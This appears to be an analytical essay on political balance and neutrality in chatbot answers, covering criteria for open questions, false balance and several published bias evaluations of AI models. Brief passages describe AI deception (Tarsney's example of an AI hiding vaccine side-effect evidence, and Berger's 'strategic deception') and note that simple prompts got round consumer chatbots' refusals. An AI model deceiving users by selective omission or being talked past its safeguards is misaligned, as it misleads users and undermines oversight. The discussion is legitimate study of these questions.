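The simplest criterion is that a question is open if many people disagree about it. The philosopher of education Robert Dearden, writing in 1981 about what schools should teach as controversial, objected that a stubborn enough group could then make the shape of the earth controversial. He proposed instead that a question is controversial when people can hold opposing views on it without any of those views being contrary to reason. This criterion is epistemic because it depends on the reasons for each view, not on how many people hold it.

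Michael Hand defended the epistemic criterion in 2008. He thinks education should equip pupils to believe things for good reasons. In his view, a teacher who presents a settled question as open misinforms pupils about how good the reasons are, and critics of false balance make very nearly the same complaint.

Political criteria are based on public life instead. In *The Political Classroom* (2015), Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy consider whether an issue has traction in places such as ballots, courts or party platforms. Under another version, a moral question is open unless the shared values of a liberal democracy, such as equal rights, already answer it.

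Under Wikipedia's due-weight policy, editors represent each significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of its popularity among the public or the editors. If a significant minority holds a view, an editor should be able to name prominent adherents easily. A view held by a tiny minority may get no mention except in an article about that view. For instance, the article on the earth need not discuss the belief that it is flat.

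Here is how the criteria apply to a settled fact, a live scientific dispute and a moral question:

| Criterion | Have humans caused most recent global warming? | Does a higher minimum wage cost low-skilled workers jobs? | Should the law allow assisted dying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people disagree | Open | Open | Open |
| Experts disagree | Settled | Open | Unclear who the experts are |
| Due weight | Little or no space for dissent | Substantial space for both views | Space according to published sources |
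| Epistemic (Dearden, Hand) | Settled | Open | Probably open |
| Political traction | Open in some countries | Open | Open in many countries |

The climate question shows why neither public disagreement nor political traction can decide matters of fact. If they did, a party could reopen any scientific question by putting a denial in its manifesto. The other criteria all give the same result here, so a chatbot can answer yes, explain why scientists think so, and describe the sceptics' arguments if the user asks.

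In Koehler's experiment, a panel of economists split almost evenly on whether a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, with 38% agreeing, 36% disagreeing and 27% uncertain. Equal and proportional balance would produce nearly the same answer in this case. But both could leave out the uncertain 27%, who belong to neither side, and an answer should mention them.

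Assisted dying is a harder case because doctors know more than other people about pain and prognosis, but that doesn't make them authorities on whether the law should let someone choose death. Due weight has a similar weakness. If 70% of published articles favoured legalisation, it would be strange to give opponents 30% of the space on that basis, because the share of articles might only reflect who becomes an academic.

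Hand also uses the epistemic criterion to close moral questions. He has argued that all the arguments for thinking homosexual acts wrong fail, so schools should not teach the question as open, even though many parents consider it open. A criterion based on political traction would have treated the morality of slavery as an open question in the United States in 1850, which is a strong point in Hand's favour. But his approach requires somebody to decide which moral arguments fail. A teacher decides this for one class, with oversight from parents and a school, while an AI developer would decide it for hundreds of millions of people.

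Using different criteria for different kinds of question seems most defensible. For factual questions, the epistemic criterion is right, and expert agreement is usually the best available sign of how it applies. A developer should need a much stronger case to declare a moral question closed, and real political disagreement is a good reason for caution. Many questions have both factual and moral parts, which need to be separated first. For example, economists' near-unanimity about the carbon tax is about which policy cuts emissions more cheaply, not how much a country should sacrifice to cut them.

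### Someone has to set the weights

Critics correctly object that proportional balance gives somebody the power to decide how much space each view deserves. Equal balance is easier to carry out, but that doesn't make it impartial, because someone must still decide which two views get half the space each. In the painkiller case, this division weights two trials as heavily as eight.

False balance also rewards people who manufacture doubt. If journalists or chatbots must present an opposing expert, an industry that is losing an argument need only provide one. Tobacco companies spent decades funding research and spokesmen to keep the link between smoking and cancer looking disputed. Proportional balance makes this more expensive, since a few paid dissenters would get little space.

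The more serious worry is that experts are sometimes wrong. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress, while Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium caused most of them. Marshall and Warren were right, and later won a Nobel Prize. A chatbot that followed due weight in 1984 would have given their theory a sentence at most. Equal balance would have given it as much space as the accepted view, but it would have done the same for the many dissenters of that decade who were wrong, and nobody at the time could reliably tell them apart.

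A chatbot can limit the damage from a mistaken consensus by giving the dissenters' best reason along with the weight each view carries. Mentioning in one sentence that two researchers had found bacteria in most of their ulcer patients would have let a curious reader investigate further, without suggesting that the profession was evenly divided.

Developers can also weight competing positions using systematic reviews or published surveys of experts instead of their own judgement. Outsiders can inspect and dispute these weights, and an answer can name the review or survey it uses. These sources cover only some questions, and they go out of date, as the IPCC's changing conclusions show.

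With published weights, a factual answer also doesn't need a strict boundary between open and settled questions. Any such boundary would be arbitrary. Koehler counted both the carbon tax, with 93% agreement, and higher taxi fares at busy times, with 86%, as matters of consensus, but a cutoff of 90% would make the first settled and the second open. An answer that gives the percentages can treat them almost alike. Moral questions have no such figures, and on those it makes more sense to ask the people on each side whether an answer represents them fairly, as maximum equal approval does.

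## Whether a neutral selection of facts exists

A chatbot can learn from published reviews and surveys how much support each position has. But it still has to choose which facts to mention, and a sceptic will say that no choice is neutral. If the sceptic is right, a balance rule might only replace the developer's slant with the regulator's.

The argument is similar to Raz's about helping and not helping, but it concerns facts. It has four premises:

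1. An answer can contain only some of the relevant truths.
2. Which truths are relevant depends on the question and on people's values.
3. No way of dividing evidence into countable items is better than all the others.
4. Changing the order or wording of the same items changes their effect.

Sceptics conclude that nobody can select facts neutrally. Some go further and say that no selection is more neutral than any other, which would make a balance rule pointless.

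### Too many truths

The first premise is true. Reports on ten painkiller trials could fill thousands of pages, but a chatbot's answer might have room for only 200 words.

But a summary can leave things out without losing anything that matters. Statisticians call a summary "sufficient" if it preserves all the information in the data about a particular question. If the ten trials were equally large and carefully run, "eight of ten trials went well" would be a sufficient summary for someone who wants to know whether the drug works. A reader could reach 64 to 1 from that sentence as easily as from the full reports. Real trials differ in size, length and quality, so a short summary usually loses something, though some summaries lose much less than others.

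The second premise is about relevance. Stray argues that nobody can present the facts without some criterion for which matter most and how to interpret them. A patient who once had an opioid addiction will mostly care whether the painkiller is addictive, while a lorry driver may care more about drowsiness. In the dispute over assisted dying, some people want to know how often patients feel pressured to die. Others think the practice would be wrong even if that never happened, so the figure matters much less to them.

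Still, a question largely determines which facts are relevant to it. If a patient asks whether a drug relieves pain, trial results are relevant because they are much more likely under one answer than the other, while the colour of the pill is irrelevant. People with very different values can agree on this. A chatbot can also ask the patient what they care about. The claim that no selection of facts is neutral is stronger when the question itself is about values, because choosing which aspects to discuss can then favour one side.

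### Counting ten findings as three

The third premise is the most technical, and the painkiller example is enough to prove part of it.

So far the tally has been eight findings for the drug and two against. Imagine that one research group ran all eight successful trials and published them together as a single study. Each trial doubles the odds that the drug works, so the study has a likelihood ratio of 2⁸, or 256. The two bad trials still halve the odds each. The tally is now one finding for the drug and two against, but a patient who starts at even odds ends up at

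256 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 64 to 1

which is exactly where they ended up before.

The two bad trials can be divided too. If each took place at four hospitals and each hospital published its own result, there would be eight findings against the drug. Each finding might have a likelihood ratio of about 0.84, because 0.84 to the fourth power is about 1/2. Together, the eight findings would still divide the odds by 4.

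| How the researchers publish | Findings for | Findings against | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every trial separately | 8 | 2 | 64 to 1 |
| Good trials as one study | 1 | 2 | 64 to 1 |
| Bad trials hospital by hospital | 8 | 8 | 64 to 1 |
| Good trials as one study, bad trials by hospital | 1 | 8 | 64 to 1 |

Grouping independent findings differently changes the number of likelihood ratios but not their product, which measures the strength of the combined evidence. A rule based only on the number of findings on each side therefore cannot track that strength. If a chatbot divided its space in proportion to the number of findings, publishing the good trials together would cut the supporters' share from four fifths to one third. Anyone who wanted more space for their side would have a reason to publish in small pieces.

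Grouping similar findings together doesn't remove the problem, because someone has to decide which similarities matter. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if all possible groupings are equally important, any two things are as similar as any other two. For example, there are 16 ways to pick a group from four trials, counting the empty group, and every pair of trials appears together in exactly four.

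Philosophers of science ran into a related problem when they tried to measure how close a false theory is to the truth. Pavel Tichý proposed a method based roughly on counting a theory's mistakes. *Conceptual dependence of verisimilitude* recounts David Miller's objection that translating the theory into another language reverses the result.

In Miller's best-known example, the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster says it is cold, rainy and windy, which is one mistake. Another says it is cold, dry and calm, which is three. Miller then calls weather "Minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is hot and windy or cold and calm. The true weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. In these terms, the first forecaster said it was cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan, which is three mistakes. The second said it was cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan, which is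 only one.

One objection is that "Minnesotan" is a contrived word and that ordinary words are better for counting mistakes. Medicine also has an ordinary unit, the clinical trial. Public registries list trials individually, so a rule could count registry entries. This would stop people from gaining space by splitting results across several papers, but it would give a trial with 30 patients as much weight as one with 30,000.

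A better reply is to weigh the evidence instead of counting it, because its total weight doesn't depend on how a writer divides it. The third premise is therefore a successful objection to rules that count findings, but not to rules that weigh them. The objection is harder to answer on questions of value, which have no likelihood ratios to multiply. A writer could present respect for a dying person's choices as one argument for assisted dying, or divide it into arguments about autonomy, dignity, privacy and freedom of conscience.

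### The same facts in another order

The order of the facts makes no difference to an ideal reader, because multiplying the same likelihood ratios in any order gives the same product. Real readers are less consistent, and wording can affect them a good deal.

In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some participants read how many patients in a hundred survived each treatment, and others read how many died. The two descriptions contained the same information, but 18% of those who read about survival chose radiation, which carried no immediate risk of death, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. The wording also affected doctors' choices.

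A chatbot can reduce this effect by giving both figures, such as "of 100 patients, 90 survive the operation and 10 die". It can also randomise the order of its points so that any advantage from coming first cancels out across users, though each user still sees only one order. Order doesn't always matter, and it made no detectable difference in Koehler's experiment with the economists.

Some word choices are harder to balance. Supporters of a change in the law usually say "assisted dying", while many opponents say "assisted suicide", and a chatbot that uses both terms throughout will be tiresome to read. Stray mentions that Google Maps shows different borders depending on the user's country. A map can mark a border as disputed, but one of the governments may object to that too.

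The fourth premise is therefore true but fairly modest. It shows that no list of facts is neutral under every presentation, but not that every presentation is equally slanted. The difference between 18% and 44% suggests that some presentations distort people's choices much more than others.

### Four ways to fill six places

Even if the sceptic is right that no selection of facts is perfectly neutral, it is useful to define what a neutral one would be. Four definitions seem reasonable. A neutral selection could be a random sample of the facts or an equal number of facts from each side. It could also be one that gives the reader the same beliefs they would form from all the evidence, or one they would endorse if fully informed.

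These definitions conflict. For example, a chatbot might have room to describe only six of the ten painkiller trials to a patient who takes each trial at face value. If the patient's confidence started at 50%, hearing about all ten trials would raise it to 98%.

| Definition | Trials described | Where the patient ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Usually five good and one bad | 80%, 94% or 98% |
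| Equal numbers | Two good and two bad | 50% |
| Matching the full evidence | Six good | 98% |
| Informed endorsement (Tarsney's version, below) | At least as many good as bad | 50% or higher |

Random sampling is attractive because nobody chooses which trials to include. A random sample of six trials will include both bad trials 33% of the time, one of them 53% of the time and neither 13% of the time. Two patients who ask the same question on the same day could therefore get noticeably different answers.

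A random sample also requires a list to draw from. If the list contained every fact about the drug, most answers would include irrelevant ones, such as the factory's address. If it contained only relevant facts, someone would have to decide what was relevant.

Random sampling also depends on how the trials are counted. If there is room for only two items, a random draw from the ten separate trials has a 1 in 45 chance of picking both bad ones. If the eight good trials count as one study, there are only three items, and the chance rises to 1 in 3.

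Including equal numbers of good and bad trials would leave two places empty, because there are only two bad trials. This is false balance again, and the result also depends on how the trials are counted. If the good trials were combined into one study, an answer with one finding from each side would leave the patient with odds of 128 to 1, or 99%.

### Matching the full evidence

An answer matches the full evidence if the reader ends up believing what they would have believed after seeing all of it. This standard seems closest to what people want from an honest summary, at least on questions of fact.

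Let *s* be the number of supporting trials in the answer and *o* the number of opposing ones. The patient ends at odds of 2^(*s* − *o*) to 1. All ten trials together give odds of 2⁶ to 1, so an answer that gives the patient the same odds needs *s* − *o* = 6. The answer has room for only six trials, so *s* + *o* can't exceed 6, and the only solution is six supporting trials and no opposing ones.

A rule requiring both sides would therefore forbid the only answer that matches the evidence. The closest answer the chatbot could give under the rule would be five good trials and one bad, which leaves the patient at 94%. To include a bad trial and still match the evidence, an answer needs room for at least eight trials, seven good and one bad.

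This proof assumes that the chatbot describes the trials one at a time. A summary such as "eight of ten trials went well" mentions both sides and matches the evidence, so a chatbot should use summaries where it can. The conflict returns when findings are too different to summarise in a single figure, as they often are.

A patient who reads the matching answer, which describes six good trials, will have the right level of confidence in the drug but may wrongly think that no trial has failed. If they later hear about the two bad trials, they will halve the odds twice, to 16 to 1, because they don't know that the answer also left out two good ones. They may also stop trusting the chatbot.

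In this simple case, hearing about six of the good trials has the same effect as hearing about all ten, however confident the reader was to begin with. A patient who starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 would reach only about 6% either way. But the selection a reader needs does depend on what they already know. A patient who has already heard about the two bad trials needs to hear about all eight good ones, while a patient who has heard about the eight good ones needs to hear about the two bad ones.

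Trust matters even more. The earlier patient who distrusts drug companies gives each good trial a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 and ends at 35% after all ten trials. The answer with six good trials would leave this patient at 64%. An answer with one good trial and one bad one would bring them to 35%, which is almost exactly right, but would leave the trusting patient at 50%.

So no selection of six facts matches for both patients. To match for everyone, a chatbot would have to guess whom each user distrusts and choose facts accordingly, which is uncomfortably close to the selective steering the rule is meant to prevent. A patient's distrust also may not deserve this much respect, since 35% is the wrong answer if the companies ran the trials honestly.

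### What an informed reader would endorse

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, uses the reader's own judgement as the standard for deception. He defines a statement as deceptive about a question if it tends to move a person's beliefs away from those the person would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". Under these conditions, the person has seen all the available information relevant to the question and has had enough time to think about it.

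Tarsney deliberately doesn't assume that the person reasons well or draws the right conclusions. He wants conditions that researchers could actually put people in, at least approximately, to see what they then believe. Deliberative polls come fairly close to such conditions.

His definition covers true statements. One of his examples is a news channel that constantly reports crimes by members of one group, suggesting without saying so that the group is unusually criminal. He describes this as presenting "an unrepresentative sample of relevant facts". The definition doesn't depend on the speaker's intentions, so it can be applied to AI systems without settling whether they have any.

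Tarsney considered an objective standard, such as whether the person ends up believing what the evidence supports, but rejected it because it could justify deception. Under such a standard, an AI system might hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that people would reach the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. He doesn't want AI systems to treat people this way, and he thinks that deciding which beliefs are justified would in practice mean promoting the beliefs of developers or regulators.

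The test is fairly lenient. For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the person's starting probability and *q* the probability they would endorse when fully informed, with *q* higher than *p*. An answer passes if it leaves them no further from *q* than they were, so their final probability can be anywhere from *p* to 2*q* − *p*. If *p* is 50% and *q* is 60%, that range is 50% to 70%.

The trusting patient would presumably endorse 98%. Showing them only the two bad trials is therefore deceptive, and adding one good trial to satisfy a mention duty does not change that, because the patient still ends below 50%. Showing two good trials and two bad ones passes, as would refusing to answer, because the patient stays at 50%. Describing all eight good trials and hiding the bad ones also passes, because it leaves the patient at 99.6%, which is much closer to 98% than 50% is.

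Tarsney's definition is therefore a test of whether an answer misleads people, and it doesn't identify a neutral selection. An advantage of its leniency is that one answer can pass for people who disagree about whom to trust, even when no answer of that length could match the full evidence for all of them. If the suspicious patient would still endorse 35% on reflection, an answer with six good trials deceives that patient but not the trusting one. An answer with five good trials and one bad brings the trusting patient to 94% and the suspicious one to 45%, so it passes for both.

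The test also works for questions of value, because it depends on what people conclude and doesn't require likelihood ratios. But, like the steelman duty, it can't detect the omission of unpublished trials, because Tarsney counts only information available to humanity as a whole, such as records on the public internet.

Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects to definitions like Tarsney's because they include relatively simple and less dangerous behaviour. He would reserve "strategic deception" for a system that causes someone to believe something false, represents it internally as false, and acts because it is aiming, in some minimal sense, at that result. A chatbot that omits the eight good trials because they were missing from its training text deceives under Tarsney's definition but not under Berger's.

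Berger's definition seems better for finding AI systems that pursue hidden goals, but the scope of Tarsney's is more useful for a balance rule, because the patient is equally misinformed whether or not the chatbot had a goal.

To apply the test properly, researchers would have to measure many people's beliefs on many questions before an answer, after it, and again once those people were well informed. Tarsney says this is not "remotely realistic to do at scale", since testing a single model would take thousands of hours of human work.

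He also discusses a low-effort approximation from earlier work by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which users ask a truthful AI system whether they would change their minds after researching the topic for a day. The question is a good one, but someone who receives a campaign message often can't ask it, and an unwary user won't think to.

Tarsney would rather have a second AI system check statements for misleading omissions and add context for the reader. That context is also a selection of facts, so the sceptic can object to it on the same grounds. Tarsney recognises part of this problem. He would want the law to require such a system only if there were very strong assurances that its training was politically neutral, and he suggests gathering the human feedback used in training from a random sample of the population.

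### More and less one-sided

None of these definitions yields a selection that is neutral for every purpose and every reader, but some selections can still be worse than others. Similarly, no flat map of the earth is perfect, but a map that omits Africa is worse than one that includes it.

An economic model suggests that rules can help even when full disclosure is impossible. In *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, Fishman and Hagerty (1990) studied a party that can reveal some but not all of what it knows. They showed that, under certain circumstances, limiting its choice of what to reveal makes the disclosure more informative.

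The painkiller example shows why. Suppose a company may show two of its ten results, and everyone knows it wants the drug to look good. If it can choose freely, two good results should raise the reader's confidence in the drug only from 50% to about 53%, just as two bad results meant little when the reader knew the speaker had picked them. If the company must show the first two trials it registered, two good results should raise that confidence to 80%, and two bad ones should lower it to 20%. Eight trials stay hidden in both cases, but the reader learns much more from the two results when the company can't choose them.

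In *Differential Bias*, Palomino, Potthast and colleagues (2022) propose asking which of two texts is more one-sided instead of judging each text as biased or unbiased. They think the line between biased and unbiased depends on the reader's background and convictions, and comparing texts avoids having to draw it. The answers produce a partial ordering, in which some pairs of texts may remain unranked.

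One study tested whether people can compare the bias of two texts. Workers on a crowdsourcing site read pairs of short texts on topics such as tidal energy. Each text contained four arguments from a debate website. The workers judged which text was more biased, or whether they were equal. One group started with no guidance. Another first received an explanation of why the balance of arguments matters and had to pass a test on telling arguments for a proposal from arguments against it.

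Workers without this preparation were right 52% of the time on average, and those with it 64%. Random guessing among the three possible answers would be right about a third of the time. On the hardest version of the task, which gave no hints about which side each argument was on, the figures were 38% and 58%. The preparation probably helped, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from training, because the entry test also removed people who couldn't do the basic task. Either way, people don't seem able to judge one-sidedness reliably without help.

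The study also had to define which answers were right, and its definition brings back the problem of counting. Palomino and colleagues scored each text by

one-sidedness = |arguments for − arguments against|

so a text with two arguments on each side scores 0 and a text with four on one side scores 4. Comparing two texts doesn't require a zero point, but this scale has one, at equal numbers. It would rank an answer with two good painkiller trials and two bad ones as perfectly balanced, and an answer with four good trials as completely one-sided. The balanced answer leaves a trusting patient at 50%, while the one-sided answer leaves them at 94%, much closer to the 98% that the full evidence supports.

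Some workers gave reasons for their choices other than the number of arguments. One thought a text on animal testing was more biased because its arguments were more emotional. This counted as a mistake under the scale because the texts were equally one-sided, each arguing for only one side. The worker may well have noticed a real difference that the scale doesn't measure.

The researchers also limited each pair of arguments to one aspect of the topic, because the philosopher Jan Albert van Laar distinguishes leaving out one side's arguments from leaving out an aspect of the issue. An answer on assisted dying could give two arguments for each side, all four about hospital budgets, and score 0.

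### Whether a ranking is enough for a rule

A ranking is more reliable where different ways of measuring one-sidedness agree. The smallest useful example has room for only two trials:

| Trials described | Difference in number | Trusting patient (98% on full evidence) | Suspicious patient (35% on full evidence) | Chance in a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good | 2 | 80% | 55% | 62% |
| One good, one bad | 0 | 50% | 35% | 36% |
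| Two bad | 2 | 20% | 20% | 2% |

On every measure, showing one good trial and one bad trial is better than showing two bad ones. The split is more even, both patients' beliefs end up closer to what they would be with the full evidence, and the pair is more typical of the ten trials. Whether two good trials would be better still depends on the measure. They would inform the trusting patient better, but the suspicious patient would be better informed by one of each.

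The sceptic is therefore right about the comparison between the top two rows but wrong about the bottom one. Someone who wants to make a good drug look useless would choose the two bad trials, but there is a better selection on every measure in the table.

A pass-or-fail rule has to rank answers by how one-sided they are and set a cutoff, which will be somewhat arbitrary. Arbitrariness alone isn't a serious objection, since speed limits are arbitrary too. They work because everyone agrees which of two cars is faster. But people agree which of two answers is more one-sided only in the clearer cases, so a precise cutoff would often penalise answers that are better, by some reasonable measure, than the ones it permits.

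A comparative rule would not require a neutral selection of facts to exist. It could forbid a developer from giving an answer when another of the same length would have been less one-sided on every reasonable measure. The rule would leave many disputes unresolved and could never certify that an answer was neutral. On questions of value, it could compare answers by how much people on all sides approve of them.

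Answers to factual questions should be judged mainly by how closely they bring readers' beliefs to what the full evidence supports, because counting arguments would reward false balance. An inspector could then prove a violation by producing an answer that brings readers closer, without having to define a perfect one.

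## Measuring and auditing balance in AI answers

Comparing answers by how well they inform readers requires measuring readers' beliefs, which is slow and expensive. Developers, journalists and academics have built quicker tests, in which people or other models score a chatbot's answers for political balance. The tests use different definitions of neutrality, so one chatbot can do well on some and badly on others.

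### Mirror-image requests

In a paired-prompt test, researchers send a model requests on the same topic from opposite political sides and compare the quality of the answers. Anthropic published an automated version in November 2025. It has four steps:

1. Choose a disputed topic and write two opposing requests about it, for example one from a Democratic and one from a Republican point of view on healthcare.
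2. Send each request to the model separately.
3. Have another model, the grader, read both answers and score them.
4. Average the scores, counting every pair equally.

Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with nine types of task, including persuasive essays, analytical questions and funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures. Even-handedness is high when both requests in a pair get helpful answers of similar depth, with evidence of similar strength. Opposing perspectives is the share of answers that acknowledge the other side, for instance with "although" or "however". The refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines.

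Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. A model can get full marks for even-handedness without acknowledging opposing views, if it writes equally rousing essays for users on each side. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than the other five models, but in only 46% of its answers. Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 did so at similar rates (35% and 31%), although their even-handedness scores were 28 points apart.

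Equal treatment across requests mostly helps people who want the case for their own side and worry that a chatbot will argue it badly. Someone who asks a plain question reads one answer and never sees the answer to the matching request from the other side, so the second measure matters more for selective steering. But an answer can satisfy even that measure with a weak objection introduced by "although", which makes the measure similar to the mention duty discussed earlier.

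Even-handedness also suits some questions better than others. Suppose one user asks for evidence that the painkiller works and another asks for evidence that it doesn't. Eight trials suggest that it works and two suggest that it doesn't, so honest answers would differ in strength, and a grader looking for similar strength would probably mark the pair down. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* notes that in some studies, models that focused on factual accuracy appeared politically biased when the facts pointed one way.

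### The same measures in 2026

Claude models have since improved on all three measures. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is a developer's report on a model it is releasing), Anthropic says the model acknowledged opposing perspectives in 75.8% of its answers on claude.ai, the company's chat site, compared with 59.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely to do so than Opus 4.7.

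Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. Without claude.ai's standing instructions, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of requests, down from 5.1%. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives more often than any other recent Claude model.

Anthropic adjusts the test between releases, so small differences between cards mean little, but the rise from 46% to about 76% is large. It's hard to say what the right figure would be because many of the requests are for persuasive essays, and a user who asks for one side may reasonably want only that side.

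The gains in even-handedness appeared mainly in responses to requests to argue for something. Opus 5 more often treated the two essays alike, while Opus 4.8 was more likely to develop one side more fully or attach disclaimers to only one essay. Mythos 5.1 improved on requests to persuade the user and to write humorous stories with a political point.

A score of 98.3% leaves little room to tell good models apart, and it could hide a serious slant. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics, with nine pairs per topic. A model that was unfair on every pair about two topics and perfect on the other 148 would fail 18 pairs and still score 98.7%. The score also doesn't distinguish a model that shortchanges each side equally often from one that always shortchanges the same side.

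### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI published an evaluation in October 2025, a month before Anthropic's. It has five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging in tone from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The strongly conservative one is a demand to know why the military isn't dealing with an invasion.

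GPT-5 Thinking reads each answer and scores it from 0 to 1, where lower is better, after looking for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political viewpoint
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- asymmetric coverage, or one-sidedness that the user didn't ask for
- refusing political questions without a valid reason

OpenAI counts an answer as neutral if it meets the company's own published standard of objectivity, under which the reasoning, coverage and facts should stay the same however the user slants the question. It found its models nearly objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderately biased on emotional ones. Strongly liberal questions had the largest effect on objectivity. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Asymmetric coverage was among the three most common forms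 of bias.

Even the example answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard did not score zero. A score therefore has no obvious meaning on its own, and is more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether a particular model is biased.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed signs of political bias. Most answers in the sample presumably had nothing to do with politics. If only one in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all answers would equal 10% of the political ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the low figure partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

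### Thirty words from each chatbot

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports a Washington Post test of six models. Schaul gave the models political questions written by academics and told them to answer in no more than 30 words. He read each answer and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both, counting those with both as balanced.

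The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 presented only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Anthropic said Claude normally has more room for context. Thirty words is tight, and a chatbot that would otherwise give each side a paragraph may choose one side when it has room for only a sentence. But Gemini fit both sides into the same length, and people do ask for short answers.

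Schaul's method also rewards balance equally on every question. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, which helped its score. The Decoder points out that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so a one-sided answer to those questions might be better.

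### What readers perceive

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes an earlier study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, the political scientists who wrote Schaul's questions. They put 30 questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On this measure, an answer is neutral if readers don't see it as slanted.

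On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Republicans perceived a slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats in models from seven. Readers perceived the most slant in OpenAI's models, four times as much as in Google's, and the second most in xAI's. On average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

Readers can notice an omission when they know the debate well. One model argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and people rated its answer as left-leaning. They would probably miss more omissions in an answer about banking regulation, where few could say what was left out. Hall also accepts that an accurate answer may seem slanted and an inaccurate one neutral.

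### One company, several rankings

In the autumn of 2026, researchers in Sweden had six models do 77 kinds of writing task on 107 Swedish political issues, producing just over 148,000 texts. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes how they classified each text as for, against or neutral towards a proposal and compared the results with the parties' positions. GPT stood out for mostly neutral and balanced texts, and Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender.

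The results for three companies look like this:

| Test | What counts as neutral | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Opposing requests get equally good answers | 97% | 89% | 96% |
| User ratings, 2025 | Readers perceive no lean | Near neutral | Strongest left lean | Second-strongest left lean |
| Schaul, 2026 | Each answer includes both sides | 93% both sides | 80% left only | 40% left only |
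| Chalmers, 2026 | Texts take no side, or fall between the parties | Near the middle | Most neutral | Clear outlier |

Google's models do well in every test. OpenAI's models rank last of the three in every American test but first in the Swedish one, while Grok ranks nearly at the top in Anthropic's test and last in the Swedish one. The researchers tested different versions in different languages, so some of these differences may reflect real changes in the models. The political center in Sweden also differs from the one in the United States.

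Part of the disagreement would remain even if everyone tested the same model. A model might write excellent essays for either side on request but give a single left-leaning reason whenever someone asks a plain question. It would do well on the essay requests in Anthropic's test and fail Schaul's completely. Another might respond to everything by saying that the issue is complex and people disagree. Readers might see no lean in that, but an evaluator looking for arguments from both sides would find none.

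Results differ again when models are forced to choose. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a study by the research studio Convovo, which asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterms and told them not to hedge. Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97%. Convovo used the developer interface, and the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok initially declined to answer the same question, though the study's leader said simple prompts could get round this.

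Convovo's result may reveal a preference that affects other answers, but it doesn't show how balanced those answers are. Someone could firmly intend to vote for one candidate and still describe both fairly.

Scores that combine several kinds of failure are harder to interpret. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that in a study by Forum AI, four chatbots' answers about elections failed "on accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time. The 90% is not a rate of bias, because an answer with no political slant could fail for a factual error or a poor source.

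### Graders who agree with each other

Most of these tests use a model as the grader, and Anthropic checked whether the choice of model mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of even-handedness judgments and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time.

These figures are less impressive than they sound, because most pairs pass. The six models' average score for even-handedness was about 90%. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of pairs and choose which ones at random. They will both pass a pair 81% of the time and both fail it 1% of the time, so they will agree on 82% without reading anything. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the graders achieve:

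kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two models' kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.56, which indicates moderate agreement. If the human graders also passed 90% of pairs, their kappa would be only about 0.17.

Agreement between graders shows that a measurement is reliable, meaning that another grader would give much the same result, but not that it is valid, meaning that it captures balance. Two graders who learned from similar text could easily share blind spots. If both think the secular case against assisted dying is the whole case, they will agree that an answer that omits the religious case is complete.

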